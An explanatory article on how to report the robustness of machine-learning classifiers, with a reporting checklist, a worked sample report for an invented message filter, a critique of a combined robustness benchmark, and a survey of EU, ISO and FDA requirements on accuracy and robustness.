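Someone reading a test report usually can't repeat the test and has only what the tester wrote down. Testers can easily leave out the choices that most affect the result, such as how severe the typing errors were. A careful tester already has nearly all the information a reader needs.

### What to report

1. The source, date and size of the clean data, the share of each class, and any overlap with the training data.
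2. Each perturbation, with its limit or severity. For newly collected data, where and when they were collected.
3. How people checked that the labels still held, and on how many inputs.
4. Whether the training data included the same changes, or that this is unknown.
5. Clean and shifted accuracy side by side, with confidence intervals.
6. The confusion table for each condition.
7. How many inputs went from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right, for each class.
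8. The result in the worst condition as well as the average.
9. The threshold for an acceptable result, and when the tester chose it.
10. The conditions that the tester didn't test, and any that she tested but left out.

Even official documents can omit the first item. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Assessment of Machine Learning Classification Performance* (2023) is the Indian edition of the international specification ISO/IEC TS 4213. Its table of benchmark results gives AlexNet an accuracy of 63.3% on ImageNet and a top-1 error of 37.5%. Top-1 error is the share of images for which the model's first answer is wrong, so the two figures should total 100%, but they total 100.8%. They presumably come from different tests, which the table doesn't identify.

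The specification also describes an overlap that a search for duplicates would miss. If a classifier has to tell native from non-native Spanish speakers, and the training and test data contain different recordings of the same person, the classifier can score well by recognising that person. For messages, the report should therefore mention shared authors as well as shared messages.

The confusion table matters even more when there are several classes. In one of the specification's worked examples, overall accuracy is 85.9%, but the classifier correctly identifies only 65 of the 223 members of the rarest class (29%).

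The tester should list every condition she tried because some results may look significant by chance. If 20 perturbations have no effect and she tests each independently at the 5% level, the chance of at least one "significant" result is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Leaving out bad results is worse, since almost any classifier would look robust if she reported only the conditions it handles well.

### A sample report

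The report below is for the invented message filter. It uses the earlier counts for 1,000 messages with and without typing errors, and adds two conditions. In one, a program removes all punctuation. In the other, the tester searches for typing errors that get an attack past the filter. She does this only for malicious messages, because an attacker has no reason to get harmless ones blocked.

| Item | Entry |
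|---|---|
| Clean data | 1,000 messages, a random sample of one company's mail from March 2026; 100 are malicious. No message or author also appears in the training data |
| Typing errors | Two random errors per message, made by a program; one copy of each message |
| No punctuation | One copy of each message; 41 messages had no punctuation to remove |
| Searched typing errors | Up to 200 versions of each malicious message, with at most two errors each. A message counts as caught only if the filter catches the original and every version |
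| Label check | Two people who didn't know the labels read 300 copies with random errors, 300 without punctuation, and all 55 searched versions that newly got past the filter. No label had changed |
| Training | The developer added no artificial errors, but the training messages contain an unknown number of ordinary ones |
| Threshold, set in February 2026 | Recall may fall by at most 10 points, and the whole 95% interval for the fall must lie within that limit |
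| Not tested | Errors made by people, several changes at once, more than two errors, other languages, other companies' mail, new kinds of attack |

The results follow, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| | Clean | Typing errors | No punctuation | Searched typing errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positives / false negatives | 90 / 10 | 60 / 40 | 88 / 12 | 35 / 65 |
| False positives / true negatives | 18 / 882 | 9 / 891 | 19 / 881 | – |
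| Accuracy | 97.2% (96.0–98.1) | 95.1% (93.6–96.3) | 96.9% (95.6–97.8) | – |
| Recall | 90% (83–94) | 60% (50–69) | 88% (80–93) | At most 35% |
| Malicious: right to wrong / wrong to right | – | 32 / 2 | 3 / 1 | 55 / 0 |
| Harmless: right to wrong / wrong to right | – | 3 / 12 | 3 / 2 | – |
| Fall in recall | – | 30 ± 10 points | 2 ± 4 points | At least 55 points |
| Within the threshold? | – | No | Yes | No |

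Recall averages 74% over the two random changes and is lowest, at 35%, under the search. Like any result from an attack, the 35% is an upper bound on worst-case recall.

The report supports the claim that this filter caught about 90% of the malicious messages in one company's mail, and about 60% of them once each had two random typing errors. It doesn't support a forecast for another company's mail or any claim that the filter can withstand an attacker.

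The result for punctuation depends on the limit chosen. Recall fell by 2 points, and the interval for the fall extends to 5.9 points, which is within the limit of 10. If the limit were 5 points, the measured fall would still be within it, but 100 malicious messages would be too few to show that the filter met it.

### "97% accurate and robust to noise"

A seller could describe the same filter as "97% accurate and robust to noise". Its accuracy figures support that, but few buyers would guess that two typing errors per message make it miss 40% of attacks. A buyer would have to ask:

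- Which messages was the filter tested on, and when?
- How many were there? If the filter got 97 of 100 right, the 95% interval runs from 91.5% to 99.0%. With 9,700 of 10,000, it runs from 96.6% to 97.3%.
- How many of the messages were malicious? If only 3% were, a rule that calls everything harmless is also 97% accurate.
- Is the 97% for clean messages or noisy ones?
- What was the noise, and how much of it was there?
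- Does "robust" mean that accuracy hardly fell, that few predictions changed, or that the filter withstood an attack?
- How large a drop would have counted as a failure, and did anyone decide this before the test?
- Did the noise lead to more missed attacks, more false alarms, or both?
- Did anyone check that the noisy messages still deserved their labels?
- Had the filter trained on the same kind of noise?
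- What else did the seller test, and what happened?

A seller who saved the predictions can answer most of these quickly. If the seller can't, the buyer could run 100 of her own malicious messages through the filter, with and without typing errors. That would measure recall in each case to within about 10 points, enough to notice a fall from 90% to 60%.

### One combined score

The sample report needs two tables for one small filter. A buyer comparing 30 filters would probably prefer one number for each. *A Comprehensive Assessment Benchmark for Rigorously Evaluating Deep Learning Image Classifiers* (Spratling, 2023) proposes such a number for image classifiers. Spratling argues that researchers usually test on only one or two kinds of data, so a model can look robust because nobody has tested it on the kind on which it fails.

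The benchmark uses five kinds of image: clean, corrupted, attacked, images of objects that aren't in any of the classes, and meaningless images such as random pixels. The classifier may reject an image instead of labelling it. The tester sets one confidence cut-off for all five kinds, such that the classifier accepts 95% of the clean images it would label correctly. A response counts as correct if the classifier

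- accepts the image and gives the right label, or
- rejects an image that it would have labelled wrongly.

For unknown objects and meaningless images, only rejection is correct. The score is the share of correct responses for each kind of image, averaged over the five kinds so that a kind with more datasets does not carry more weight.

The table shows three classifiers for CIFAR-10. PixMix is a training method that blends images with fractals and other patterns. The last row is the leading model on RobustBench under the usual 8/255 limit, and its network is much larger than the other two. The last column averages only the first three kinds, for a user whose classifier will never receive the other two. This average is not part of the benchmark.

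| Model | Clean | Corrupted | Attacked | Unknown objects | Meaningless | Average of five | Average of first three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 with PixMix | 92.9% | 85.4% | 5.6% | 88.0% | 99.7% | 74.3% | 61.3% |
| ResNet-18 with adversarial training | 85.5% | 80.3% | 68.6% | 49.8% | 13.3% | 59.5% | 78.1% |
| RobustBench leader | 92.0% | 86.7% | 86.4% | 59.3% | 21.2% | 69.1% | 88.4% |

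The case for the benchmark is strong. The top-ranked model on RobustBench confidently assigned a class to almost four out of five meaningless images, a weakness that RobustBench doesn't test for. An attacker could exploit it by sending random pixels, without computing gradients. The benchmark's scores also share a unit, so they can be averaged, whereas averaging an accuracy with an AUC would be meaningless.

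But this is mostly an argument for testing on five kinds of data, rather than for averaging the results. The weakness on meaningless images shows in the column for those images but not in the average. Someone who chose by the average would pick the PixMix model, which responds correctly to only 5.6% of attacked images. If their classifier never receives unknown objects or meaningless images, that model ranks last instead of first. Equal weights match real use only if all five kinds of image are equally common and errors on them equally harmful, which can't be true for many users.

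The score also doesn't show how often a classifier rejects an image instead of labelling it. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 for CIFAR-100 labels 57.5% of clean images correctly but scores 66.9% on them, because it gets credit for rejecting images it would have mislabelled. That credit is reasonable, but someone has to deal with the rejected images.

The cut-off also affects the results. When Spratling set it to accept 99% of correctly classified clean images instead of 95%, the score of an ordinary ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 fell from 63.0% to 48.1%, and its rank among five training methods fell from third to last. PixMix stayed first.

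Spratling accepts that the choice of datasets favours some models and the separate results are needed to find a model's weaknesses. A combined score is useful for sorting a long list of models if the weights are public and were fixed before the test. It should appear next to the separate results so that users can apply weights that suit their own inputs.

### What the law and official standards require

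In the European Union, the main rule is in the AI Act. *Article 15*, as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and keep it throughout their life. Providers must declare accuracy levels and the metrics they used in the instructions for use. This declaration requirement doesn't mention robustness, but Article 13 requires the instructions to cover it. Systems must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, and the required safeguards include, where appropriate, measures against adversarial examples.

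Article 15 specifies no metric or threshold. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but until these exist the provider has to work out what level is "appropriate". Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 74* reproduces some guidance from the Act, which says the level should suit the system's purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. Fraunhofer FOKUS's compliance guide, *Article 15*, lists the suitability of accuracy thresholds among the points that need a judgement in context rather than a yes-or-no check.

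These duties don't apply yet. They were due on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, as National Law Review reports, postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment, education and biometrics;
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into products that already fall under EU safety law.

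The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cites late technical standards in its opening as one reason for the delay. The delay gives a company that sells a classifier for job applications until December 2027 to comply, but it would be sensible to start saving paired predictions now.

ISO/IEC TS 4213, the specification with the AlexNet table, covers measurement in much more detail. It defines accuracy, precision, recall and many other metrics, and advises against using accuracy to compare models unless the classes are reasonably balanced. It requires that test data not overlap with training data, and that all models in a comparison be tested on the same data. The list of what to report is only a recommendation. It includes the source, size and composition of the data, how people established the correct labels and how reliable those labels are, and the counts of true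 and false positives. The specification also recommends reporting significance tests, or disclosing that there were none.

The specification sets no pass mark, and its list of what to report doesn't include perturbations. A draft successor, ISO/IEC's *Performance measurement for AI classification, regression, clustering and recommendation tasks*, will cover more types of task.

The ISO/IEC 24029 series is devoted to robustness. *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021) is an overview. The 2023 part covers mathematical methods for proving that a network is robust. These methods can end in a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion. The draft of part 3 (2025) covers statistical tests and is the most relevant to accuracy drift. Voting on the draft has closed, according to ISO's page, but the text may still change.

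Under the draft, an organisation must describe the conditions in which it will use the network and the perturbations it expects. It must document and justify its choice of test data. It must also test perturbations separately where possible, and in meaningful combinations. The sample report on the message filter would not meet the requirement to test combinations, because the tester never combined typing errors with missing punctuation.

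The draft also requires a threshold before the test, but leaves its value to the organisation, which must justify it. A network then counts as robust in a given respect if the measured drop in performance is below the threshold. This rule has two weaknesses:

- **Choice of metric.** With accuracy as the metric and a limit of 3 points, the message filter passes the test with typing errors. With recall and a limit of 10 points, it fails. The draft does require a metric that suits the task, which for a filter against attacks should rule out accuracy alone.
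- **Sampling error.** The rule compares the measured drop with the threshold and ignores the confidence interval. The filter's accuracy drift is 2.1 points, but the interval extends to 3.5, so the true drift may well exceed 3 points. A small test makes a lucky pass more likely.

In the United States, the FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) describes what manufacturers should submit for medical devices that use AI. It covers validating performance and monitoring devices in use, and includes an example of a model card, a short summary of a model for its users. It also recommends collecting evidence on whether a device works similarly well for different groups of patients. FDA guidance isn't binding even when final, so no figure in the draft could serve as a legal pass mark. The agency decides which tests a device needs according to its risk.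 It has put the final version on the B-list of its guidance agenda, which is for lower-priority documents.

| Text | Status | Metric | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Law, applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Provider chooses and declares it | "Appropriate" level, no number |
| ISO/IEC TS 4213 | Published specification | Defines many, with advice on when to use them | None |
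| ISO/IEC 24029, part 3 | Draft standard | Several options, including the drop in performance | Required in advance, value left to the organisation |
| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices | Draft guidance, not binding | Recommendations only | No binding figure |

A buyer therefore can't tell how accurate a classifier is from a statement that it "complies with ISO/IEC TS 4213" or "meets Article 15". She still needs the declared figures, the conditions under which they were measured, and the threshold the provider chose.
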